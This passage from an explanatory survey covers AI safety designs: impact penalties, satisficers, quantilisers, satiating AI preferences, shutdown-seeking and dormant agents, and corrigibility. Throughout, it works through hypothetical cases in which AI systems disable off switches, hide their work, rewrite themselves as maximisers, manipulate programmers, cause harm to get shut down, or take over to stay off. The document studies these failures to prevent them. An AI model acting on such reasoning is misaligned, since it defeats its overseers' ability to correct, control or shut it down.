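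Safety therefore depends mostly on the words "do nothing else". *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) is about that part of the problem, getting a system to leave the rest of the world alone simply because doing more is unnecessary. It is difficult to say exactly what this requires, because making the strawberries uses electricity, warms the room and moves air, and over time those small changes affect the weather.

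Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed the utility function

U = u − μR

where u is the score for the task, R measures the system's impact on the world, and μ sets how heavily that impact counts. They want u to have a maximum that isn't too hard to approach, so that no success is worth an enormous impact. To measure R, they compare the world in which the system is on with one in which a fault in a wire prevented anyone from switching it on.

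One version uses millions or billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. For each combination of values these facts could take, the system estimates how much being switched on changes the probability of that combination, and R is the largest change. The designers don't have to list every kind of harm. They hope a machine couldn't take over the world without disturbing some of the facts.

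Setting μ is harder. In this invented example, the strawberry machine can do nothing, work carefully, or take over the world's laboratories.

| Plan | Task score u | Impact R if nobody notices the strawberries | Impact R if they cause a sensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Work carefully | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.78 |
| Take over | 0.999 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If nobody notices the strawberries, careful work is best for any μ between about 0.13 and 90, so the designers have plenty of room for error. If the strawberries cause a sensation, no value of μ makes careful work best, and the machine does nothing when μ is above about 1.25 and takes over when it is below that.

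Armstrong and Levinstein warn that one could start with a very large μ and lower it until the machine did something useful, but the machine might do nothing for a million steps and then jump straight to dangerous behaviour. Even the news that an AI had achieved something might affect economic policy and the future of AI research, which would count as a large impact. The measure also gives the machine a reason to hide its work, because work that stays secret has less effect on the world.

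Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making exceptions for effects that people want. In their example, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and two AIs must aim a laser at it by supplying one coordinate each. Each AI has a goal that concerns only the case in which the other is off. The laser would miss in that case, so supplying the correct coordinate would have little impact, and both AIs supply it. Since both are in fact on, the laser hits. The arrangement fails if the AIs can move around and discover each other. They also note that many AIs could have a large impact together even if each had a small one, which is a problem for any plan to divide a large project into small tasks.

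### The vase put back on the belt

A penalty for changing the world can also make a system undo its own work. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, demonstrated this with a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase will break if it reaches the end. The agent gets 50 points for taking it off, and the task lasts 20 steps. At every step the agent receives

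r − β × d

where r is the task reward, d is a measure of how far the world now differs from a comparison world, and β is the weight of the penalty. If the comparison is with a world in which the agent did nothing at all, the vase in that world is broken. An agent that has rescued the vase therefore keeps paying for the fact that it is intact.

Suppose the agent loses one point per step, and it takes the vase off early enough to lose 18 points if it leaves it off. Its total is then 50 − 18 = 32. If it collects the 50 points, then puts the vase back and lets it break, it might lose only four points and end with 46, so it does that instead.

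In the experiments, some agents rescued the vase and then put it back. On a scale where 1 means rescuing the vase and leaving it alone, and 0 means putting it back, agents with no penalty scored 0.98. Several of the penalties based on complete inaction, which were meant to make the agents safer, brought the score down to 0.

The undoing also depends on what kind of goal the agent has. The 50 points reward an event, so the agent keeps them whatever happens to the vase later. If it instead earned points for every step the vase was safe, and these outweighed the penalty, it would leave the vase alone. But it would then have a state goal, and so a reason to guard the vase against anyone who might knock it over.

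Comparing the world with its starting state also kept the vase safe, since the vase was intact at the start. This method failed in another small test, where the belt carried a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. With two of the three measures of change that Krakovna and colleagues tried, the agent took the sushi off the belt, because the person eating it would have been an irreversible change from the starting state.

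The proposed solution is to compare the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing on its latest step only. This penalizes the agent once for each change, when it makes the change. After the rescue, the intact vase is part of the comparison world, so the agent doesn't reduce its penalty by breaking it. To catch delayed damage, the method also predicts what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on, so putting a vase on the belt counts as harmful immediately, even though the vase breaks several steps later. Every penalty that used this comparison did well in both tests.

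The same rule can discourage useful tidying. If a milk-fetching machine opens the fridge, the rule immediately penalizes it for the food that would spoil if it never touched the door again. One step later, the rule compares the machine's actions with leaving the door open, so closing it doesn't cancel the earlier penalty. Once the machine has its milk, it may leave the fridge open. Breaking a rescued vase and closing a fridge both undo the machine's work, so the penalty would need to reflect something about what people value to distinguish between them.

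Doing nothing isn't always harmless either. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any point would cause a crash. The car would get no penalty for spilling coffee, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Their exact method also needs a perfect simulator and compares every pair of possible situations, which is practical only in tiny artificial worlds.

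They also tested whether a penalty would stop an agent from disabling its off switch, using complete inaction as the comparison. Two of their measures have one version that penalises only lost options and another that penalises any change in options. With the first version, the agent disabled the switch, presumably because staying on gave it more options. With the second, it left the switch alone, but penalising every change can also discourage changes that people want.

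## Systems that settle for good enough

An impact penalty changes what a machine maximises, but the machine still picks the highest-scoring plan. Other designs weaken the maximising itself. The economist Herbert Simon wrote in 1956 that living things mostly "satisfice", or settle for a good enough option, because they rarely have the information or brainpower to find the best one. A house seller who satisfices sets a price and takes the first offer that meets it.

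Her rule combines a standard with the order in which offers arrive. Writers on AI usually keep only the standard. They define a satisficer as a system that accepts any action whose expected utility reaches a set threshold, without specifying how it chooses when several actions qualify. A satisficer's safety depends heavily on how the designer makes it choose.

### Nine expected paperclips

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, imagines a machine whose utility is the number of paperclips it makes and whose threshold is an expected utility of 9. Once it is 90% sure that it has made ten, it has met the threshold. It then has no reason to make an eleventh or to recount the first ten, even though some doubt remains of the kind that kept Bostrom's machine counting.

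A designer could instead put the limit in the utility function, which would assign 1 to at least nine clips and 0 to fewer, and still have the machine maximise. But the machine would then check endlessly again, so the threshold has to apply to expected utility.

A satisficer that judges plans by expected utility can accept absurd ones. A commenter under Armstrong's post describes a plan with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips. Its expected utility is 10, so the satisficer may take it and almost certainly end up with nothing. A maximiser whose utility levels off at nine clips would value that plan at practically zero and make nine clips instead.

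The larger problem is that the threshold excludes plans that are too unlikely to succeed but doesn't limit what else a plan may do. Suppose a machine has made its million paperclips, estimates a 0.99 probability that it has succeeded, and accepts any plan with at least that probability of success. It could then halt or recount the paperclips. It could also cover the planet with counting machines, as long as that doesn't lower the chance of success.

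The discussion under the post also covers a requirement that the expected utility never later drop below the threshold. The machine could then blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the threshold, since its estimate can't fall if no new information arrives. People might welcome that if the job were finished, but in one case in ten, Armstrong's machine would be wrong about its ten clips and would never find out.

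### Permission to become a maximiser

Armstrong's own worry concerns a satisficer that can rewrite its program. Compare two machines with the same knowledge and abilities, one of which maximises U while the other satisfices. Whenever they choose differently, the satisficer's choice has an expected utility no higher than the maximiser's. Writing E for the expected value,

E(U, if the machine maximises) ≥ E(U, if the machine satisfices)

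unless other people or machines treat maximisers worse. So if the satisficer has any plan that reaches its threshold, turning itself into a maximiser and letting that maximiser take over the job will reach the threshold too. The original plan may be complicated and the rewriting simple, in which case Armstrong thinks rewriting is the easier way to succeed. He concludes that people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless their programs contain very good rules against this trick.

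The inequality shows that a satisficer may become a maximiser without breaking its own rule, but not that it prefers to. If the original plan is already good enough, the machine is indifferent between the two, and ease makes no difference unless the design takes it into account. One way to do that is to take the first acceptable option, as the house seller does, because simple or familiar plans tend to turn up first. A machine that searched through short programs might soon find one that rewrites it as a maximiser. A machine that started with ordinary ways of making paperclips would probably settle on one of those first.

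Sometimes a satisficer can meet its threshold only by rewriting itself as a maximiser. BruceyB, another commenter, imagines Sally the Satisficer on a game show, with a threshold of 9 paperclips. The host tosses a coin, and if Sally loses she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10. Sally knows she would accept the 9, so her expected total is 8.5, which is below her threshold. A maximiser would hold out for 10 and have an expected total of exactly 9, so Sally rewrites herself as one.

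Sally could also reach 9 with a much smaller change, a binding promise to refuse the first offer. If she chose a whole strategy before the coin toss, she could choose one that includes refusing, without changing her program. Armstrong accepted that point but drew the gloomier conclusion that a satisficer choosing among whole strategies will often behave like a maximiser already.

How often a satisficer chooses the maximiser's plan depends on its threshold. When the threshold is far below the best achievable score, many ordinary strategies meet it. As it approaches the best score, only the maximiser's plan and its near equivalents are left. An easy task can have a low threshold, but a very hard one may leave the satisficer few plans to choose from.

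A satisficer that can't edit itself could still build a separate maximiser to do the work. That maximiser might carry on after the satisficer had stopped, like the Mercury machine's helpers.

### Most of the acceptable outcomes

The power-seeking theorem of Turner and colleagues covered only optimal policies, which left some hope that systems that optimised less would also seek power less. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that the tendency to seek power doesn't depend on optimality.

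Their simplest example has the same structure as the earlier choice between being switched off and two rooms. Pac-Man can go left and die to a ghost, or go right and end up with either a cherry or an apple. The three endings are worth 10, 5 and 0, and a maximiser again stays alive in four of the six ways of assigning those values. A satisficer with a threshold of 3 chooses at random, with equal odds, between the endings worth 10 and 5. It is certain to survive in the two cases where death is worth 0, and has an even chance in the other four. Averaged over all six, it survives two thirds of the time, as often as the maximiser.

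This happens because a rule that depends only on the values treats the endings alike, so across the six cases it picks each one equally often. Two of the three endings require staying alive, so even a system that deliberately picked the worst ending would survive in four of the six cases.

Turner and Tadepalli call the underlying property retargetability. A way of making decisions is retargetable from a small set of outcomes to a larger one if swapping the values assigned to outcomes turns every preference for the smaller set into a preference for the larger. If n separate swaps do this, then among the variants of any goal, at least n times as many favour the larger set as favour the smaller. The theorem doesn't apply to a program that walks into the ghost regardless of the values, because that program isn't retargetable.

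The satisficer in the theorem chooses an ending at random, which is very different from moving at random. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination, as opposed to turning the steering wheel at random. Most destinations are far away, and reaching them takes skill. In their example, the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an early learning program called DQN explored so poorly that it never left the first room, so no change in its rewards could send it anywhere else. Go-Explore, a later program, explores much better and can probably learn to reach many more places. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive systems will generally be more retargetable.

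Like the earlier theorem, this one is based on counting goals, so it supports weaker conclusions about a satisficer with one known task. It also assumes that the satisficer is equally likely to choose any acceptable outcome. If 990 of 1,000 acceptable plans involve seizing something, a machine that picks one at random will seize something 99% of the time, even though it has no preference for doing so. A machine that stopped at the first ordinary plan it found might never seize anything. Thorstad criticises this theorem, among others.

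### Drawing from what people might do

If the danger comes from choosing blindly among acceptable plans, the designer can give the system a better way to choose. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a method she called quantilisation, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. The system starts with a trusted distribution over actions, such as one that weights each action by how likely a human is to take it. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks one at random in proportion to the original weights.

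With q = 1, the system copies the trusted distribution. As q shrinks towards 0, it approaches a maximiser that chooses only among actions the distribution includes.

The design comes with a guarantee, and the proof is short. Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted distribution, and let c(a) be the harm it does, which can't be negative. The quantiliser discards everything outside the top fraction q, then scales up what remains by 1/q so that the probabilities add up to 1. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as it was:

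Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected harm of the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the trusted distribution

Suppose a person choosing an action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 then has at most a one-in-ten-thousand chance of causing it per choice. A maximiser has no such limit, since it would cause the disaster every time if the disastrous action scored best. The quantiliser's designers don't have to define the harm or even think of it, whereas an impact penalty depends on measuring the right thing. According to MIRI, quantilising is the best strategy among those that keep the risk this low.

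The guarantee weakens over many choices. If each choice has at most a one in ten thousand chance of disaster, the chance over a thousand choices is at most 10%. The guarantee is also useless if people are careless to begin with. If the trusted distribution causes a disaster once in a hundred choices, the bound for q = 0.01 is 100%.

How a quantiliser behaves after finishing a job depends on what the trusted people do. Imagine factory managers who have just completed an order for a million clips. Mostly they stop, sometimes they recount, and very occasionally they call in auditors. If auditors raise the chance of success most, and a recount raises it a little, the probabilities are:

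| Action | Managers | Quantiliser, q = 0.5 | Quantiliser, q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 90% | 80% | 0% |
| Recount | 9.5% | 19% | 50% |
| Call in auditors | 0.5% | 1% | 50% |

The stricter quantiliser always checks, because it imitates the most thorough 1% of managerial behaviour. But it doesn't build a planet-sized counter, since no manager does. Once the delivery deadline has passed and all actions tie, the ranking has no effect. If the system then draws from the whole trusted distribution, it stops 90% of the time.

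The same reasoning answers part of Armstrong's worry. Building a maximiser is a good way to reach a threshold, but not necessarily to quantilise. If the people whose choices make up the trusted distribution would build one only once in a billion choices, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 would do so at most once in ten million. Turner and Tadepalli's proof covers quantilisers only when the trusted distribution gives every option equal weight, so it doesn't apply when that distribution is modelled on people's habits.

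The main difficulty is getting a quantilizer to do work that people couldn't do themselves. If a person would stumble on the design for Yudkowsky's strawberries once in a trillion attempts, q has to be around one in a trillion for the system to pick that design reliably, which makes the guarantee worthless. *When to use quantilization* describes where the method fits better. A teacher writing the utility function may forget to penalise some failures, but she shouldn't forget the mistakes she often makes herself. The utility function can then deal with common mistakes, while the guarantee limits the rare ones.

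Taylor also found that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games. A commenter on the forum post *Laziness in AI* gives an example of how small risks could add up. Building a bomb takes ten steps, and each action the system takes has a 0.1% chance of being the next step. If no completed step is undone, the system finishes the bomb after 10,000 actions on average. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilisation to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm for small, fully specified worlds.

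Modern AI systems are harder to make settle for good enough, because developers train them instead of writing their decision rules. A reply in the comments on a newsletter by Forethought, a research organisation, calls how to train a quantiliser an open problem. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* goes further than Taylor by looking for designs that have no utility function.

### One want that never fills up

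A trained system might have many motives at once. Yudkowsky and Soares argue, in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that one insatiable want makes the whole set insatiable. Suppose one preference gives up to 1 point for the first unit of resources and nothing for any more, while another gives a millionth of a point for every unit. After the first unit, each additional unit still adds a millionth of a point, so a system that maximises its total points keeps collecting resources.

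They think messy goals make this more likely. If a system had 100 preferences, and each independently had a 5% chance of being insatiable, the chance that at least one was insatiable would be over 99%. But the argument works only for a maximiser, because a satisficer with the same preferences can stop once their combined satisfaction reaches its threshold.

Joe Carlsmith, who was about to join the AI company Anthropic when he wrote his reply, doubts the argument even for systems that pursue long-term outcomes. He questions whether an AI would have so many different motives, since it might end up caring only about some version of reward. More importantly, he argues, an insatiable preference gives a system one reason to take over the world, but the system may have stronger reasons not to, such as disliking the methods or fearing what happens if it fails. He says Yudkowsky and Soares tend to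 assume that taking over would have almost no downside for the AI.

Suppose a system can get 1 point by cooperating, which satisfies its modest preferences. A successful takeover would bring 1.01 points, and a failed one 0. Trying is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 99%. If the system also had an aversion to deceiving people that subtracted 0.02 points, and it couldn't take over without deceiving them, it wouldn't try even if success were certain.

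The result depends on the insatiable preference being small. A preference can be impossible to satisfy fully and still add very little, as when utility keeps rising towards a limit it never reaches. If the preference instead valued every galaxy as much as the first unit of resources, the prize would be worth billions of points and the system would accept terrible odds, as the paperclip maker did. Carlsmith also grants that a powerful enough system would have little reason to fear failure and could find a route to power that didn't violate its particular scruples. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with strange motives to turn down power.

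AI systems' motives may be partly familiar. Carlsmith thinks training on a vast amount of human writing makes it more likely that human concepts will structure what these systems want. Many human wants can be satisfied. For example, people who have eaten stop looking for food, and most don't try to secure far more than they need.

### A lazy machine and its hard-working helper

In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people are less easily satisfied than they seem. They ask whether someone who claims to have no vast ambitions would wipe out malaria if a friendly, reliable genie made it easy. Laziness can hide large desires that people would act on if doing so took little effort, and a more capable mind gets more done with the same effort. But nearly everyone would welcome the end of malaria, so accepting the genie's help is poor evidence that someone would also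 seize power over others if that were easy.

*Laziness in AI* proposes penalizing a system heavily for hard work, especially work in the near future. One commenter suggests measuring effort in joules. A system that valued smiles could then prefer saying something friendly over wiring up everyone's facial muscles, which would take much more energy.

The designer has to decide whose effort to penalise. Suppose a job takes the machine 1,000 units of effort, and writing another program to do the job takes 10. Penalising only the machine's own effort gives it a reason to write the program, however hard that program then works. The program is the harder-working mind that Yudkowsky and Soares warn about. Their case is stronger here than Armstrong's because the penalty may lead the machine to prefer building such a program, whereas nothing more than the possibility of building a maximiser follows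 from his satisficer's goal. Penalising the effort of everything the machine builds as well would remove the reason, if the designer could keep track of all that effort.

The supplement's discussion of lazy AI also includes the claim that satisficing AIs aren't a "stable equilibrium". Even an indifferent machine with a one-in-a-thousand chance of turning itself into a maximiser at each choice would have about a 63% chance of having done so after a thousand choices, and a maximiser would have no similar reason to change back. If a trusted distribution gave that step a one-in-a-billion chance at each choice, the risk over a thousand choices would be about one in a million before any quantilising.

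Yudkowsky and Soares accept that developers could train a system to seem lazy by penalising it whenever it did more than a problem required. They predict that this laziness would be a "surface patch" that would wear off as the system became capable enough to cure cancer. In their view, a mind that pushes the world in some direction has a simpler and more stable structure than one that pushes a little, avoids pushing too much, and also avoids building anything that pushes harder. They describe the analogy with lazy people and the sum of preferences as simplifications of this deeper reason. Their view is a prediction about what training will produce, based on past research on the problem, so better evidence about trained systems could overturn it.

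### Paying for cheap wants

*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, asks whether developers could simply satisfy some of the unwanted preferences a system has already picked up. It compares such preferences to hunger. Hungry people may lie or steal to eat, so stable societies try to let them get food honestly. Developers could likewise give a high score to an AI that wants one from a grader, using very few resources, as long as nobody catches it undermining their control.

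Under the proposal, developers find the right payment by offering the AI a choice between a guaranteed payment and, say, a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most, with a neutral outcome the other 1% of the time. They adjust the guaranteed payment until the AI is roughly indifferent between the two. During real work, they give the AI that payment whenever it appears to cooperate, perhaps with a small bonus for doing well.

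An AI whose preferences all take few resources to satisfy would then attempt a takeover only if its chance of success exceeded 0.99 times its confidence that the developers will keep their promises. That threshold is about 89% if the AI is 90% confident, and about 50% if it is 50% confident. Developers therefore have to keep their promises even in experiments. Redwood Research worries that an AI may still doubt them, because developers have so much control over what it believes.

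The AI's wants must also be ones that can be fully satisfied. A high score on today's task is an event goal, and giving the AI that score once can satisfy it. An AI that wanted its score to stay safe forever would have a state goal, and it would still have a reason to guard the scoring machinery no matter what it was given. Redwood Research likewise excludes the wish to influence which version of the AI its developers deploy, and any desire for reward as a means to long-term power.

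The biggest obstacle is probably finding out what an AI wants. The post describes trying a version of the offer on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which mostly denied having preferences. In one of two attempts it reluctantly chose a donation to charity, and in the other it declined to choose. A summary of its reasoning included a denial that it was secretly seeking reward, so it may have thought that admitting to such a wish would be unwelcome. It may also have had no such wish, and two attempts are too few to tell.

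Satisfying an AI's easily met preferences could also make things worse. If an AI is 90% interested in scores and 10% interested in power, satisfying the first interest leaves power as its main motive, although the AI would still risk losing what developers give it if it got caught. Redwood Research therefore wants developers to be reasonably confident that the AI has no more ambitious preferences left. A satisfied AI might also try less hard, for example by giving up after its code fails a test for the tenth time. Further training might fix that, but it might also teach the AI to want more than developers can easily provide.

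The hope is that satisfying an AI's desires will work for a limited period, while the AI mostly wants to help and isn't strong enough to overpower its developers. If the AI does sloppy safety research because it wants high scores, satisfying that desire may free it to do the research properly. Redwood Research doesn't expect payments to restrain an AI vastly more powerful than humanity, because such an AI could be almost certain of winning.

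## A system whose only goal is to be shut down

Redwood Research would look for wants that a system already has and that take little to satisfy. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson instead propose building systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. Each system would have to do a useful job before people switched it off. Nobody would have to make it care about the job, because it would do the work in order to be switched off.

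In one example, developers worry that a system will learn to hack. They lock its shutdown button in a safe secured by cryptographic codes, and offer it access to the safe in exchange for completing tasks. As long as the system can't hack, it does the work. If it learns to hack, it opens the safe, presses the button and stops.

### An alarm that nobody has to watch

Goldstein and Robinson think this early warning may be the proposal's biggest advantage. Developers could detect other abilities in a similar way. If they put the shutdown procedure on a web page, a system that learned to get online would use it to shut itself down. If they locked a robot in a room and put its shutdown button in the next room, the robot would press the button once it escaped. Nobody would have to monitor the system for these abilities, because it would shut itself down when it gained them.

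The trap has to be easier to break into than any other target. If the codes on the safe are harder to break than a bank's, a system could rob banks long before it trips the alarm, perhaps to buy the computers it needs to open the safe. Breaking a strong code also takes a very long calculation, so a system with no other way to reach its button would have the same reason to seize computers as Minsky's theorem prover. Goldstein and Robinson want doing the job to be the easiest route to shutdown, and any other route to require much greater ability. That is easier to arrange for a short job than for curing cancer.

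They also admit that the alarm fails if the system never acquired the shutdown goal and only acts as if it had during testing. A very capable system may also shut down immediately, without doing any work. They regard this as a useful failure because it shows the developers that their barriers were too weak.

### Writing the goal down

Shutdown is much easier to define than human flourishing. It could mean, for example, that the system's use of computing power falls below a set level. Developers could train for it by putting a button in the training environment and giving a large reward whenever the system presses it and shuts down. The same goal would work for any job, whether making paperclips or managing a business, because developers would only need to change what the system must do before it can shut down.

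Training could still go wrong. A system might learn to value pressing the button rather than being shut down, which would give it a reason to disconnect the wires and press the button all day. Commenting on a draft that Goldstein and Robinson posted online, a writer called Gwern objected that a model trained on many tasks would learn to seek the button only in the one environment where pressing it had been rewarded. The reply was that agents built on language models can be given their goal in plain English. But the system may have a different goal from the one a person states.

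The designers also have to make the goal favor earlier shutdown. Every machine eventually breaks down or loses power, so a machine that only has to be off at some time will almost certainly succeed by doing nothing, and has little reason to work for it. Favoring earlier shutdown makes the machine work, but also gives it a reason to look for shortcuts.

### No one left to recount

The other claimed benefit is that the system would avoid entrenchment, because it can't keep acting once it has shut down. Entrenchment is Goldstein and Robinson's word for the endless making and checking that Bostrom described in his example of the million paperclips.

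A system whose only goal is to be shut down also has less reason to doubt that it has succeeded. Unlike a belief that it has made a thousand paperclips, a belief that it has ceased to exist can't be mistakenly held, because the system would have to exist to hold it. Goldstein and Robinson borrow this point from Descartes, who argued that anyone who is thinking can be certain of existing.

Any entrenchment would therefore have to come before the button is pressed. The button might fail, and people might then never let the machine try again, which could give it a reason to disempower them first. Goldstein and Robinson reply that attacking people is a less reliable way to get shut down than pressing the button. People who notice an attack can also end it by letting the machine shut down, an option they don't have with a paperclip maximiser.

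### Off once, or off for good

The reply holds only if the machine just needs to stop running. If it also has to stay off, success depends on what people do afterwards, and they may well switch it on again because they built it to be useful.

Take a machine whose button works 99% of the time. If it leaves people alone, there is a 60% chance that they will restart it within a century. If it tries to take over the world before pressing the button, there is a 10% chance that people will defeat it and keep it running for study, but if it wins, nobody will be able to restart it. These invented figures give the following chances of success:

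| Goal | Press the button now | Take over first |
|---|---|---|
| This run ends | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| It ends and never runs again for a century | 0.40 | 0.89 |

A system whose goal is only to end its current run presses the off button, but one whose goal is to stay off would rather stop everyone who might restart it. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Shutdown problem*, asks for a shutdown utility function, one whose best attainable outcome is that the system suspends itself safely to disk. The system must not leave behind a hidden copy that pursues the old goal and then absorbs all the matter in the universe to make sure the original stays off. *Shutdown utility function*, another entry in the online reference work Arbital, suggests it would be better still to reward safely abandoning all earlier plans, with little effect on the world, and keeping the log files.

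Goldstein and Robinson worry more about systems that seek temporary shutdown than about those that seek permanent shutdown. A system that expects to be restarted might set up defences to protect itself while it is off, especially if it has a second goal such as making paperclips. They think a system that seeks permanent shutdown may have less reason to entrench itself. The table suggests otherwise, at least where people are likely to restart the system. The safest goal seems to be for the current run to end, with no preference about what happens afterwards.

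A goal of being shut down as many times as possible would be worse than any of these. The system would have a reason to build a timer that switches it back on after each shutdown, so that it could keep shutting itself down for as long as the power lasted. Goldstein and Robinson mention that training might produce this goal by accident.

The word "itself" is also vague. If a system regards every copy and similar version as part of itself, ending one run does not meet its goal, and Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that it might try to destroy the world to make sure that all of itself is gone. Such a system would also have a reason to prevent a step in their own plan, in which developers respond to an alarm by correcting the fault and starting a new version.

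### Getting switched off by doing harm

A machine that can't reach its own off switch may be shut down sooner if it frightens people than if it works for them. Suppose its score starts at 100 and falls by one point for each day it keeps running. If it does its job, people will switch it off after 30 days, for a score of 70. If it blacks out a city, there is a 90% chance that people will switch it off the same day, for a score of 100, and a 10% chance that they will keep it running under guard until the score reaches zero. The blackout has an expected score of 90, so the machine causes it. If the job took only five days, the machine would score 95 by working, so it would do the job instead.

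A commenter on Goldstein and Robinson's draft compares a system that makes threats in order to be shut down with a machine that threatens to blow up a building unless it gets money for a staple factory. The threat is risky for the staple machine because people can respond by switching it off, and then it makes no staples, but switching off the shutdown-seeking system gives it what it demanded. The commenter grants that people could trust the bargain, since the system can't do more harm once it is off. But it may also have no reason to stop at threats if real damage would get it shut down faster.

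In the draft, Goldstein and Robinson answered that if the machine succeeded in manipulating people, the only result would be that it shut down. This is a good answer if the machine lies, for example by faking a fault in its own code, but not if it causes a blackout, because the damage comes before the shutdown.

In the more careful published version, Goldstein and Robinson accept that the machine might behave in annoying or dangerous ways, and treat this as a fault in its surroundings that developers can find and correct. They suggest responding to bad behaviour with a slow shutdown, in which people cut the machine's computing power until it has too little to manipulate anyone but still counts as on. If the slow shutdown lasts 50 days, the blackout earns the machine at most 50 points, and it does better by working.

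This holds if people can impose the slow shutdown and will stick to it. The shutdown has to last longer than the job would have taken. The machine also has a reason to sabotage the controls for slowing it down while leaving the off switch intact. And people can learn from failures only if they survive the first one. Owners can learn something useful from a machine that fills a picture library with disturbing images to annoy them, but if the machine can start an epidemic, they may learn too late.

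The draft also has a footnote about two buttons, one for a "happy" shutdown and one for a "sad" shutdown that people could use as a threat. But a machine that wants to avoid the sad shutdown has a reason to disable that button, which brings back the ordinary problem of machines resisting shutdown.

Goldstein and Robinson call the work lost to early or manipulated shutdowns a safety tax, meaning the usefulness that developers give up for safety. They suggest avoiding it by using shutdown-seeking systems only to test whether the development process is safe, and then building systems with other goals for actual use. The systems people use would then lack the alarm that a shutdown goal provides.

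### Paying a system to rest

A system rewarded for dormancy looks similar to the shutdown-seeker, but it stays available for new orders. It earns a point for each day its job is complete and it does nothing, and no points on other days.

This gives checking a downside that it lacked for Bostrom's paperclip counter, because a day spent counting earns no reward. With 100 days to go and a 99% chance that the job is complete, resting immediately is worth 99 points. If a one-day recount would raise the chance to 99.9%, it would leave 99 days of reward, worth about 98.9 points, so the system rests. With 1,000 days to go, one recount is worthwhile and a second isn't. If the rewards went on forever without discounting, the delay would never outweigh a gain in certainty, and the system would again check endlessly.

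The daily reward also creates a state goal, so the system has a reason to guard against interruptions before it goes idle. A new order that takes ten days of work would lose it ten points. It could make itself hard to wake to avoid this, perhaps by giving its owners the wrong number to call. A single reward for becoming idle would remove the reason to prevent interruptions, but it would also leave the system with no reason to stay idle.

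A capable system can also stay dormant while others work for it. It could hire a security firm by email, schedule a program to run every night, or leave a copy of itself on another computer, and then do nothing for years while receiving full reward. The recounts it gave up because they delayed its dormancy become worthwhile again, since others can do them. *Human Control* uses a mathematical model of shutdown that counts a system as off only when any subagents it has are off too, and that treats obeying the instruction to shut down as separate from being off. A dormancy reward would need a similar definition of dormancy.

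The definition is hard to apply outside the model. If the system's job was to install heating, the thermostat should keep working after the system goes dormant. The security firm should stop, even though both are working because of something the system did earlier. The developers would have to say which continuing effects are part of the job. If they required every effect to end, the system would have a reason to switch the heating off before going dormant.

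Helpers are also a problem for a system that seeks shutdown. If people will switch it off once it has made enough paperclips, it may build a specialised paperclip maker to finish sooner. Goldstein and Robinson reply that the system would consider the risk of losing control of its helper, as people do with AI, and would probably make the helper seek shutdown too. This is plausible if a disobedient helper could delay the system's own shutdown. But if the helper becomes dangerous only after the system is off, a system whose only goal is to end its present run has no reason to take precautions.

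### A system with no stake in the button

The best-known alternative to this approach has nearly the opposite aim. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. It should tolerate or help attempts to change it or turn it off, avoid deceiving its programmers, repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and preserve people's ability to correct it even when it builds other systems.

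In a small version of the problem, a system does normal work under one utility function. If somebody presses a button, it switches to a second one that rewards shutting down. The system should shut down when the button is pressed, but should have no incentive to prevent the press or to cause it. Goldstein and Robinson deliberately give up the requirement that the system have no incentive to cause the press.

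The difficulty is deciding how many points the system should get for shutting down. In this invented case, normal work is worth 10 points and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button. The system could give up one point's worth of work to falsely reassure them, which would cut that chance to 10%, or to alarm them, which would raise it to 90%.

| Points for shutting down | Leave the programmers alone | Reassure them | Alarm them |
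|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 16 | 13 | 9.7 | 15.3 |

Soares and colleagues prove in general that the system will manipulate people into leaving it on if the reward for shutdown is too low, and into shutting it down if the reward is too high. In their simple model, utility indifference avoids this by setting the reward for shutdown at the 10 points the system could get by working, so that manipulation would only waste effort.

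They prefer this to adding penalties for deception, because a penalty leaves the system with a reason to search for some form of manipulation that the penalty's wording doesn't cover. They compare this approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. But they acknowledge that none of the proposals they examine meets all their requirements, and that it is unrealistic to assume, as they do, that someone can write a utility function for safe shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson add that the exact balance of rewards would be much harder to train than a plain preference for being off.

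The two approaches also differ over correction. A shutdown-seeking system may resist people who try to remove its goal, because losing the goal would make it less likely to shut down. Goldstein and Robinson accept this because people could still switch the system off.

### What a patient agent will give up

*The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems about agents that can influence their off button, and finds that more patient agents are harder to shut down. Under certain conditions, according to the first theorem, which was mentioned earlier in the discussion of the Mercury machine, an agent with a preference about the button will act on that preference.

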